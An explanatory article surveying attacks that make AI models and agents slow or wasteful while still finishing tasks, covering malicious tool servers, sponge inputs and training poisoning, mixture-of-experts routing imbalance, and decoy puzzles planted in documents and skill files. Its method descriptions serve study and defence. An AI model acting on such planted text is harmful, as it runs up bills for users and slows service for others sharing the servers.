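# Attacks that make AI agents slow or wasteful without making them fail

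## What it means to slow an agent without making it fail

A slowdown attack makes an AI system use more time, computation, energy, money or actions than its task needs, though the system may still complete the task correctly. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on ToolBench, a set of test requests that a model answers by calling outside programs. With ordinary tools, the model solved 98.1% of the requests and wrote an average of 260 tokens per request (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). With tools from a malicious server, it wrote 81,830 tokens per request, and 96.2% of the runs were both drawn out and correct. The hardware's energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. A check of the answers alone would have shown success falling by at most two percentage points.

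The experiment ran in a simulator with canned tool replies and one tool per request, so the figures may not apply to commercial products. Even a tenth of the effect, though, would make each request about thirty times as long.

### How an agent runs up a bill

An agent is a model that works in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a search engine or a database. The surrounding software carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far, and passes the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or some limit stops it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes this cycle in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and says it is vulnerable because tool results come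 back as new input, which means a person who controls a tool or a web page can influence what the model does next.

Every stage of the loop uses resources. Reading is the least obvious use, because the model takes in the whole history at each turn. An agent that starts with 1,000 tokens and gains 1,000 more per turn reads 55,000 tokens over ten turns and 210,000 over twenty, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the reading. Servers reduce this work with a KV cache, a record of the text already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it again.

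Writing output usually takes a model more work than reading input, because the model produces one token at a time until it produces a stop signal, and each token adds work. Zhou and colleagues use output tokens as their main measure of cost because these typically account for most of the provider's fees and the load on the machines. Many models also produce reasoning tokens while they work out an answer. The provider bills for these tokens, but the user often never sees them. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

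A tool call adds waiting time, sometimes a fee, and sometimes work that outlasts the task. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents that operate a computer may start background processes with no clear end. In a robot, each extra movement takes time and battery charge. A long run also holds on to its part of the KV cache, which sits in accelerator memory that many users share. On a second set of test requests, Zhou and colleagues found that the attack raised peak use of that memory from 0.3% to 66.1%.

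The loop also gets around a common safeguard, the provider's cap on the length of a single response. If the cap is *M* tokens, an agent that takes *n* turns can write up to *n* × *M* tokens. Zhou and colleagues set the cap at 16,384 tokens, so six turns could produce 98,304 tokens without any single response exceeding it.

### The definition and the amplification factor

A slowdown attack is an input or other interference meant to increase the time, computation, energy or money a system uses, or the number of actions it takes, whether or not the task still succeeds. The attack is task-preserving if the system still completes the task correctly. Researchers also use the terms latency attack, energy-latency attack, sponge attack and resource-consumption denial of service to mean much the same thing.

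The usual measure is the amplification factor:

amplification factor = cost under attack ÷ cost of a matched clean run

A matched clean run is the same task on the same model, settings and hardware, without the attack. In the Llama case, the attacked run produced 81,830 output tokens and the clean run 260, a ratio of about 315. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, 10,000 such requests would cost $26 without the attack and about $8,180 with it. When an attack input has no clean version, Gu and colleagues divide by the median resource use of a set of comparable harmless inputs chosen in advance.

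The factor should be reported with the two measurements it compares, one from a clean run and one from a run under attack. Under the same attack, another model, Seed-32B, wrote 85,037 tokens per request, more than Llama did, but its factor was only 66 because it already wrote 1,298 tokens on a clean run. A model that normally writes little can therefore look more vulnerable than one that writes a lot, even when the attacker extracts about the same amount of work from both. The factor also depends on which resource is measured. In the Llama test, it was 315 for tokens and 561 for energy.

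### Attacks on correctness and attacks on availability

Most research on attacking machine learning concerns attacks that cause wrong outputs, such as altering a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit. NIST classes these as integrity violations, in which the attacker forces the system to misperform and produce what the attacker wants. Slowdown attacks belong under what NIST calls availability breakdowns, which disrupt other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Gu and colleagues stress that a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers may never raise an alarm, since the attacker may have deliberately left the answers unchanged.

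Some availability attacks disable a service without slowing it down or making it work harder. For example, NIST lists planted text that tells a chatbot it may not use its search tool, and planted text that garbles the output so that the software that receives it cannot read it.

In practice, slowdown attacks often make some answers wrong. Qwen-3-32B solved 94.6% of the ToolBench requests with honest tools, but under attack only 80.5% of its runs were both long and correct. The 14-point difference may include runs that stayed short and correct as well as new errors. Still, "task-preserving" describes Llama's results much better than Qwen's, and the term makes more sense for individual runs than for a whole attack.

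Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of excess output, one more likely to spoil the task than the other. "Overthinking" is output that stays on the task and stops normally but runs far longer than is useful. "Unbounded drift" is output that the task no longer guides, typically because it has fallen into repetition or loops. A model that overthinks will usually still complete the task, whereas a drifting model may not, and its user is more likely to notice.

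### One expensive request instead of a million cheap ones

In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that the network connection or the server runs out of capacity. Defenders respond by limiting how many requests each sender may make. A slowdown attack gets past such limits because it may consist of one well-formed request of normal size. The extra work happens inside the system, after it has accepted the request.

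Gu and colleagues call two older kinds of attack the closest classical relatives of slowdown attacks. The first targets hash tables, which store each entry in a slot computed from its name, so a look-up normally takes about one step. If an attacker submits names that all land in the same slot, the program has to compare each new name with every earlier one, and 10,000 names require about 50 million comparisons instead of about 10,000. The second targets regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. Some matching programs retry a failed match in every possible way, and with certain patterns each additional character of text doubles the number of ways.

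Slowdown attacks on agents are harder to analyze and prevent than those on hash tables. A programmer can read a hash table's code, work out its worst case and replace the faulty part. Nobody has proved a worst case for most neural systems. Researchers search for inputs that use a lot of computation and report the worst they found, so a published factor is evidence of what an attacker can achieve but little evidence of the maximum. Developers also cannot simply remove long reasoning and repeated tool calls, because hard tasks require them.

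### What becomes expensive, how the attacker gets in, and who pays

Gu and colleagues distinguish an attack's bottleneck, the stage of the computation whose resource use it increases, from its delivery channel, the route by which the attacker reaches that stage. An attacker can reach the same bottleneck through different channels, for example by lengthening a language model's output with a crafted prompt, a poisoned document in the collection the model searches, a hidden trigger planted during training, or flipped bits in the stored model. An attacker who controls only a prompt may also target different bottlenecks, such as the length of the answer or the server's shared memory.

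Separating the bottleneck from the channel the attack came through helps whoever has to respond. Capping output length acts on the bottleneck, so it limits the waste however the attack got in. How to remove the attack depends on the channel. Disconnecting a malicious tool server takes minutes, while removing a trigger buried in the model may mean replacing the model.

Who pays for the excess depends on the contracts. A user who pays the model provider by the token pays for the extra tokens. If an application charges its customers a flat subscription and buys tokens wholesale, its owner absorbs the cost and the customers only wait longer. A provider that sells a flat-rate plan loses capacity it could have sold to someone else, and a company that runs a model on its own machines pays for the extra electricity and hardware. The attack can also slow service for other customers on the same server,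 even if they never use the attacked agent. While the ToolBench attack on Llama ran, the speed of a separate, harmless job on the same machines fell from 3,594 to 1,672 tokens per second.

Whether the attacker pays for the extra computation depends on how the prompt reaches the agent. Someone who types an expensive prompt into their own metered account pays most of the bill, so a direct attack makes little sense unless the account is free, flat-rate or stolen, or the real target is other users of the same server. An attacker who plants the text in a web page or a tool leaves the bill to someone else. NIST notes that a third party carries out these indirect attacks and that the system's own user is often the one harmed.

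### Cases at the edge of the definition

A robot that an attacker freezes in place does less work. Gu and colleagues treat this "denial of action" as related to slowdown attacks but distinct from them, because it doesn't increase anything inside the system. If the robot stands still for a minute and then finishes the job, the attack has increased the time spent and counts as a slowdown on that measure. If the robot never moves again, there is no completed task to time, so it is better to record a failure.

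An attacker who tricks an agent into refusing a legitimate request denies the user a service, but the refusal takes less compute than doing the task would have. If the surrounding software retries after each refusal, though, the retries are extra work that the attacker caused.

Difficult tasks take a lot of time and compute with or without an attacker. If the task is a hard proof, the matched clean run is the same hard proof, so the ratio between the two runs is one. Gu and colleagues leave naturally hard inputs out of their central mechanism for this reason, along with oversized inputs and floods of requests. Someone could still send hard problems on purpose to use up a company's budget. The intent is hostile, but it doesn't show up in the comparison because no easier version of the same task exists. Quotas and account checks suit that abuse better than a search for strange inputs.

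Accidental loops fall outside the definition for the opposite reason, because the waste is real but nobody caused it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues describe the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computation the model's reasoning required saturated the available computers and interrupted the service. Nobody can tell from a cost log whether waste was deliberate, and a spending limit works equally well in either case. Intent matters later, when someone has to decide whether to fix a bug or block a supplier.

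A flood of ordinary requests is plain denial of service, because each request uses a normal amount of resources and only the total is abnormal. An attacker can also send many amplified requests, and the two effects then multiply.

Some attacks steal an agent's computing power. Zhang and colleagues describe LeechHijack, which slips the attacker's own computing jobs into an agent's reasoning while the agent's visible output stays normal. The attacker wants the results of those jobs, and the victim's higher bill is a by-product. To the person reading the bill, the theft looks like any other slowdown that still lets the agent complete its task.

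### How NIST and OWASP classify the problem

NIST lists "energy-latency attacks" under availability breakdown for systems that classify or predict, and its diagram for generative models includes "increased computation". Under indirect prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material a model will read, it lists "time-consuming background tasks", in which a short planted text makes the model do lengthy work before answering. These entries cover most of the problem, but NIST defines availability in terms of timely access, which leaves out an agent that answers promptly but costs its owner three hundred times the normal price.

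The industry's best-known list of software risks gives more weight to financial loss. It is published by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. Its category *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one use of a model to produce output. The results it lists are denial of service, economic losses, model theft and degraded service. Its entry on "resource-intensive queries" comes closest to a slowdown attack. It also includes "denial of wallet", which means running up a victim's cloud bill, but OWASP describes this as depending on a high volume of operations, which the Llama case did not need. The category is broader than slowdown attacks because it also includes floods of requests and the copying of a model through its public interface.

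Unbounded consumption ranked tenth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's top 10 security risks for LLM applications. It ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP moved it from tenth to sixth because of the resources and cost required to deal with it.

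The new rank is weak evidence of how often slowdown attacks happen. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition, but that judgement still strongly influences the ranking. Prompt injection is first, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would miss the top ten on incident counts alone. The category also combines floods, model copying and runaway bills, so the rank cannot be used to determine how much of the rise is due to each.

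## Inputs that make each computation more expensive

A neural network can use very different amounts of energy and time on two inputs of the same size. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao et al., 2020) introduced attacks that exploit this difference, using inputs it called sponge examples because they soak up energy. The difference exists partly because engineers design hardware and models to save time by skipping work that a typical input doesn't need. A sponge example leaves little work to skip, or makes the system break it into more pieces than usual.

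### Fewer zeros and more tokens

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights and adds up the products. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so some specialized chips detect the zeros and skip those multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier measurement that 44% of a network's operations, on average, involve a zero.

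Suppose a layer has a million multiplications to do, and the chip skips those where the incoming value is zero. If 40% of the incoming values are nonzero, the chip performs 400,000 multiplications. An input that raises the share to 60% makes it perform 600,000, which is 1.5 times as many. The maximum increase for this layer is 2.5 times, when no incoming values are zero. Energy use usually rises by a smaller factor than the number of multiplications, because the chip also does work that doesn't depend on zeros.

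Language models have a different weakness, which comes from how text is split up before they read it. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed dictionary. Familiar words become one or two tokens, while odd strings break into many. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one wrong letter. Some of a translation model's work grows with the number of input tokens multiplied by the number of output tokens, so doubling both quadruples that part of the work.

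### How attackers search for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues used two search methods. One of them, a genetic search, starts with a pool of random inputs and measures how much time or energy the model uses to process each one. It keeps the tenth that use the most, combines them, makes random changes and measures again. The attacker needs only these measurements, so the search also works on a remote service whose model is secret.

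A gradient-based search requires access to the model itself. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the values inside the network, then adjusts the pixels to increase those values. Shumailov and colleagues used this method only on images because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

### The original results

The largest effects were on language models. On an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), 15-character sponge examples made one English-to-German translation model use 28 times as much energy and take 24 times as long as ordinary text of the same length. Shumailov and colleagues attribute most of the increase to extra tokens, including a longer output, rather than to missing zeros. The effect varied widely among tasks with short answers. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, 50-character sponge examples only doubled energy use, and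 random characters increased it nearly as much. On a test about what pronouns refer to, energy use rose by a factor of 27.

When sponge examples from one translation model were reused on three others without a new search, the increases fell to between 1.6 and 3.3 times. An attacker who can't measure the target therefore loses most of the effect.

In the best-known result, researchers sent 50-character inputs to Microsoft Azure's commercial translator and used the response times to guide a genetic search. The slowest input they found took about 6 seconds, roughly 6,000 times the 1-millisecond average for ordinary text. The experiments took about 200,000 queries. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, so much of the delay probably came from generating them.

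In a simulation of a zero-skipping chip, the attack raised the energy use of seven image classifiers by only 1% to 3%. The increase was small because the chip also handles a lot of data that ReLU never touches. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, the gradient-based search raised the share of non-zero values after ReLU from 0.60 to 0.69. Across the whole network, the share rose from 0.869 to 0.896, or about 3%, and energy rose by the same percentage. The researchers calculated that the network-wide share could not exceed 0.981, so even a perfect attack could have raised it by only 13%.

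### Disputes about the image results

Two later groups re-examined the image attacks and reached different conclusions. According to Gu and colleagues, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, measured an energy increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, rebuilt both searches and came close to the original shares of non-zero values, averaging about 0.04 higher for the genetic search and about 0.02 lower for the gradient-based one. They did not measure energy.

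Shumailov and colleagues also reported an effect of at most 3% for images, so the dispute matters less than it might seem. Both sets of later figures come from image classifiers, so they aren't evidence against the much larger effects on language models.

Hardware is a bigger reason for doubt. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary dense GPU code generally does not skip zeros. An attacker has no saving to remove on a machine running such code.

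Müller and Quiring also found that an attacker can create sponge images without a search. They noticed that successful sponge images consist mostly of flat patches of color. The first layers of an image classifier respond to patterns such as edges, so a flat image produces results tightly clustered around zero. The network then rescales and shifts these results, more often upward than downward. A small upward shift moves the whole cluster above zero, where ReLU leaves it unchanged. A detailed image produces widely spread results, so the same shift lifts only a few of them above zero.

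On ResNet-18, nearly uniform images left 71% of values non-zero after ReLU, compared with 67% for both searches and 59% for ordinary photographs. Uniform images beat both searches on three of the seven networks and came within three percentage points of the better search on the other four. The searches took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while a uniform image takes almost no time to make. Photographs with large plain areas also came close, and a filter for strange-looking images would let them through.

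### Building the waste into the model

An attacker who takes part in training can make a model use more energy on every later input. Cinà and colleagues call this sponge poisoning. In their main scenario, a company pays someone else to train its model and checks only the accuracy of the returned model. The attacker changes a small share of the training updates so that they also reward non-zero values. According to Gu and colleagues, controlling 5% to 15% of the updates raised energy use by up to 1.57 times in a chip simulator, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The model would probably pass the company's check, and an input filter would not catch the attack because the inputs are ordinary.

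Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). On a newer chip with an AI accelerator, a fixed set of image classifications used 16% of the battery with a clean model and up to 21% with a poisoned one. The attack had no clear effect on an older chip, which fits the idea that it works by undoing an accelerator's energy savings.

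The evidence from the newer phone is weaker than it looks from the battery percentages. In the same test, the poisoned model drew 12% more power on average but finished 9% sooner, which works out to only about 2% more energy.

### A small ratio can hide a large cost

In a spiking neural network, units exchange brief pulses instead of ordinary numbers. On chips built for these networks, a unit that doesn't fire uses almost no energy, so an input that causes more pulses takes more energy to process. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three such networks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*. Their more practical attack computes one pattern of changes in advance and applies it to everything the sensor records.

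| Task | Energy per input, clean | Energy per input, attacked | Ratio | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 59 µJ | 73 µJ | 1.24 | 14 µJ |
| Handwritten digits | 3,400 µJ | 4,040 µJ | 1.19 | 644 µJ |
| Hand gestures | 8,980 µJ | 9,790 µJ | 1.09 | 808 µJ |

The gesture network has the smallest amplification factor but the largest absolute increase, about 58 times that of the spoken-digit network. Ranking the three networks by amplification factor gives the reverse of their order by absolute increase.

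These energy figures are estimates based on a published value for energy per operation, not measurements on a chip. The extra energy is also small. At one gesture per second, it is about 7 watt-hours over a year, less than a typical phone battery holds.

The fixed pattern also lowered accuracy by between 5.6 and 10.4 percentage points. A version tailored to each input preserved at least 98% of the predictions and raised the work by 1.5 to 2.6 times. For gestures, though, tailoring the pattern took about four minutes of computing per input, which is far too slow for a live sensor.

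### Models that choose how much to compute

An early-exit network saves computation by producing a provisional answer at several points, each with a confidence score, and stopping once a score passes a threshold. Easy images exit after a few layers, while hard ones go through all of them. *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack called DeepSloth, which keeps the confidence scores low by making imperceptible changes to images, so the images go through the whole network. Changes tailored to each image eliminated the savings entirely. Adversarial training, the standard defense of training a model on attacked examples, did not prevent the attack.

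The damage depends on how much latency the later layers add. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which a small device ran the first layers and a cloud server ran the rest. The attack sent at least 96% of the images to the cloud. On one set of images, average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds, a 22-fold increase. On another set, it rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds, a 1.5-fold increase, because ordinary images were already slow.

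The tailored version of DeepSloth also reduced accuracy by 75% to 99%, so the attack was not task-preserving. DeSparsify, a similar attack that preserved the answers, targets image models that discard unimportant parts of a picture as they process it. According to Gu and colleagues, it made these models keep every part, which raised computation by 44% to 100%.

Many large language models save computation by using only part of the network for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Operators usually spread the experts over several GPUs. The model runs efficiently if tokens are divided fairly evenly among them, but the router doesn't guarantee this for unusual inputs.

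The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. If each expert has its own GPU, 4,000 tokens create 8,000 pieces of work, or 1,000 per GPU when the load is even. If the router sends every token to the same two experts, two GPUs have 4,000 pieces each and the other six have none. The next layer can't start until the slowest GPU finishes, so this stage takes four times as long. Counting tokens or operations wouldn't reveal the slowdown, because neither total changes.

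*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced this kind of imbalance with simple repetitive prompts and without access to the model's internals. On clusters of eight GPUs, the time before the first word of the answer rose by 20% to 148%, depending on the setup. Gu and colleagues report that the same attack multiplied end-to-end latency on Mixtral-8x7B by 3.06. The two figures measure different delays, so 3.06 is better read as a result for one model than as a typical slowdown. Because a prompt made of repeated text has little use as a request, the attack would mainly harm other people using the same servers.

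### Which of these attacks can reach today's agents

Removing zeros is unlikely to slow the hosted language models behind most agents by much. These models generally run on GPUs with code that doesn't skip zeros, and many use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and rarely produce exact zeros. The attack is more plausible against an agent whose model runs on a phone or robot with a chip that skips zeros. Early-exit attacks matter only if the operator uses a model with early exits.

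Odd strings can affect any language model that uses a tokenizer. Ordinary English averages about four characters per token, so a text that splits into single-character tokens takes roughly four times as many. A limit on input size contains this increase if it is set in tokens instead of characters.

Expert routing is the most relevant of these weaknesses for agents, because mixture-of-experts designs are now the standard for efficient scaling, according to Huang and colleagues. Repetitive text could plausibly reach the router through web pages and tool results as well as prompts. Someone who rents the model can measure the delay, but only the provider can rebalance the experts. The slowdown of up to about three times is small compared with the 315-fold increase in output that Zhou and colleagues got from a malicious tool server. Their attack made the model perform more computations instead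 of making each one slower.

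## Prompts and documents that make a model write or reason for longer

A language model keeps writing until it produces a stop token, so an attacker can make an answer more expensive by delaying that token.

### The stop token and the output limit

At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, including the stop token, which ends the answer. If the stop token's probability were always 1%, answers would average 100 tokens. If an attacker lowered it to 0.1%, the average would rise to 1,000. Real models don't stop with a constant probability, but the example shows how a small change in that probability can make answers much longer.

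Later tokens also take longer to generate than earlier ones because the model has more text to consult, as Liu, Wang and colleagues explain in *ReasoningBomb* (2026). Doubling the length of an answer can therefore more than double the time it takes.

The cap on the length of a single response, or output limit, puts a ceiling on the amplification factor:

largest possible factor = output limit ÷ usual output length

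If a model normally writes 100 tokens and the output limit is 2,000, no prompt can make a single response more than 20 times as long. A model that normally writes 1,000 tokens can at most double its output under the same limit. In the example above, lowering the stop probability to 0.1% would give an average of about 865 tokens instead of 1,000, because the limit cuts off the longest answers.

The limit also affects whether the user gets an answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so if the reasoning uses up the limit, the user may pay for an incomplete or empty response, as Kumar, Roh and colleagues note in *OverThink* (2025). An attacker who wants to leave the answer intact has to stay below the limit.

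### Prompts that keep a model from stopping

Researchers first delayed the stop token in translation models. Zhang and colleagues describe NMTSloth, a 2022 attack that pushed a translation toward the length limit by making tiny changes to the original sentence. These long translations are easy to spot because a translation should be roughly as long as the original. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to single words also work less well on current language models, which tolerate typing errors better.

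Later attacks search for a new prompt instead of altering an existing sentence. Engorgio, from 2024, looks for one that makes the stop token unlikely throughout the output. This search requires access to the model's internal values, which most commercial services hide. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as gibberish. Another 2024 attack looks for a prompt that makes the model start its output by repeating a phrase 24 times, because a model that has begun to repeat itself tends to continue. The output is plainly babble.

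In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) reran both attacks on three open reasoning models from 2025, using grade-school math problems. Engorgio made the outputs 1.3 to 3.4 times as long and changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The repetition attack made one model's outputs 2.7 times as long but shortened another's. Miao and colleagues attribute the attacks' limited effect to the length of the outputs they aim for, because one unexpected token can make the model depart from the intended output. The reruns don't show how well either attack works on the older models it was designed for.

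Other attacks need only a model's outputs, as the genetic search for sponge examples did. Manu, Guo and colleagues (December 2025) benchmarked attacks of this kind in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*. Their strongest attack trained a small network to write a prefix of up to 64 tokens. They tested it on four open models from 2023 and 2024, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the stored numbers that make up a model).

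The prefix raised the average output of Llama-2-7B from 1,477 to 8,342 tokens, and that of Llama-2-13B-chat from 369 to 2,055. Both outputs grew by a factor of 5.6. Manu and colleagues nevertheless call the 13-billion-parameter model comparatively robust, because they divide output length by the context window, the amount of text a model is designed to handle at once, which gives 2.04 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. This score doesn't separate the text the attack added from what the model would have written anyway.

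Many of these outputs came from prompts that contained no task. One attack in the benchmark gives the model only three to seven English words. Manu and colleagues attached such words to ordinary instructions and got outputs about 2.5 to 2.7 times as long as with the instructions alone, but didn't measure whether the model still followed the instructions. Searching for such words may also add less than its complexity suggests. On Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, asking for endless text produced about 70% as much output as the words found by the search.

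### Making a model doubt itself

In Chatter Attack, Miao and colleagues search for a 20-token prefix that makes a reasoning model begin its output with a short expression of doubt, rather than produce a long, exact sequence. The search also favors prefixes that keep the model focused on that phrase and uncertain about what to write next. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the doubtful opening alone made answers about 19 times as long, and the full attack made them 31.5 times as long.

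The table gives the results on grade-school math, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Factor | Largest possible factor | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 38.7 | 99.4% → 70.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 16.5 | 99.5% → 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 64.8 | 97.8% → 71.2% |

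Only the DeepSeek model came close to its limit, so a higher limit might have increased its factor but would probably have made little difference to the other two.

Many of the long answers were useless. On harder math problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. Miao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to runs that hit the token limit before reaching a final answer. An example in their paper suggests another cause. The question was how much a babysitter had earned, but the prefix contained the meaningless words "Golf swap algorithm", and the model used all 16,384 tokens. The published part of its reasoning is about what kind of cipher a Golf swap might be and never reaches the babysitter question. Each sentence sounds reasonable, so this kind of text is harder to recognize as babble than a repeated phrase.

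A plain instruction to answer in exhaustive detail was almost as effective on QwQ-32B. When Miao and colleagues tried it, the model wrote 2,634 tokens, 80% as many as under the attack, and still got 99.3% of the problems right. The plain instruction was therefore the better attack on that model for anyone who wants longer answers that remain correct.

Miao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger and newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The attack increased its output on grade-school math from 240 to 2,860 tokens, a factor of 11.9. On three harder sets of tasks, output grew by a factor of only 2.6 to 3.2, but the attack added more tokens per task, between about 3,800 and 9,300. They give no accuracy figures for this model, so it isn't clear whether the attack affected its accuracy.

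### Puzzles hidden in retrieved text

Kumar and colleagues attack other people's requests by planting a puzzle in a web page, document or code repository that an application will give to a reasoning model. When the user asks an ordinary question, the model solves the puzzle in its reasoning before answering. The user sees a normal answer, but whoever pays for the tokens is also charged for the reasoning spent on the puzzle.

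Models can reason for longer on puzzles that people find easier. Three reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a sudoku, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because each check may reveal an error and send them back to an earlier step. Models may stop exploring sooner when they can't check their steps.

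Most of the tests use a Markov decision process, a planning problem that takes many rounds of simple arithmetic to solve. The planted text gives the model a reason to solve the problem and a way to use the result that a user would barely notice. The table shows the effect of adding one standard text to the material supplied to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Task | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Factor | Extra tokens | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
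|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 | 100% → 100% |
| Current facts (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 | 91% → 95% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 6,600 | 34% → 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 6,360 | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 6,410 | 74% → 72% |

The factor ranges from 6 to 46, even though the puzzle adds about the same amount of work to every task, because o1 normally reasons more on some questions than on others. The well-known figure of 46 comes from the questions on which it normally reasons least. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the puzzle adds about 7 cents per question, or $700 per 10,000 questions.

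Answers stayed mostly correct on the two factual tasks across the nine models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. Results on the other three tasks varied more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on object placement rose from 36% to 46%. These three tasks had only 150 questions in total, so some of the variation is probably chance.

An attacker can also tie the puzzle to the subject of a particular document, so that deleting the puzzle may also delete information the model needs. On FreshQA, this context-aware version made GPT-5 use 24.2 times as many reasoning tokens and DeepSeek-R1 12.5 times as many, compared with 6.4 and 5.8 times for a standard text. Further tuning raised these figures to 27.7 and 23.3, but more of the answers then strayed into the puzzle's subject, which a user might notice.

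Miao and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tried OverThink on their math problems. The standard text made the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers 1.2 times as long and shortened those of the other two models. The best variant for each model made answers 2.0 to 3.4 times as long. The setting may explain much of the difference, since a math problem doesn't depend on a retrieved document and the models were smaller. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1, it increased reasoning only from about 920 to 1,100 tokens. Because each group tunes its own attack to its own setting and tests rival attacks outside the settings they were tuned for, the results are good evidence that an attack can work but weak evidence about which one is strongest.

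### Newer models and coding agents

The attack still works on models from 2026. Under the standard attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. But both figures come from attacked runs, so Fable 5 may reason more about everything. The comparison doesn't include Fable 5's token count without the attack, which would show whether it does.

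Experiments on coding agents include runs without an attack for comparison. Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in README files, program code and skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Skill files worked best. OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 went from 722 to 9,175 reasoning tokens, 12.7 times as many. The increase was 4.3 times for Codex running GPT-5.4 and 2.8 times for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. All the programs passed their tests.

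Kumar and colleagues infer from the reasoning tokens that Claude Code resists the attack better than the other agents. For skill files, Claude Code's visible output doesn't support this. Its output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545 (4.2 times as many), and Codex's rose from 2,657 to 9,929 (3.7 times as many). The agents wrote extra files to work on the puzzle, so some of the extra tokens were in the output instead of the reasoning. A developer looking through the project folder might find those files.

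Images had a weaker effect. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as an unusual art style or text in another language, to 15 images. These details increased reasoning by a factor of 2.7 on Kimi K2.6, 2.2 on GPT-5 and 1.5 on Claude Sonnet 5.

### Why ReasoningBomb's 286.7 is not an amplification factor

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make models reason for a long time. Better puzzles take longer to run, so measuring each one on the victim model would have slowed training as the puzzles improved. They instead used a small network that predicts the length of the reasoning in about 0.2 milliseconds per puzzle. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.75 with the actual length on the model used for training and 0.56 on other models.

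Ten models from 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, responded to the puzzles with an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. The abstract also gives an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the output length divided by the length of the attacker's prompt.

That ratio can be high without an attack. A 20-token question with a 3,000-token answer has a ratio of 150. An attacker can also raise the ratio by shortening the prompt, without getting any more work out of the model. Liu and colleagues got the longest reasoning with prompts of up to 256 tokens, but prompts of up to 128 tokens gave a ratio of about 302. The ratio is useful for judging how much an attacker has to send. The factor of six to seven measures the increase over ordinary use, though it compares different questions, because a puzzle written for the attack has no attack-free version.

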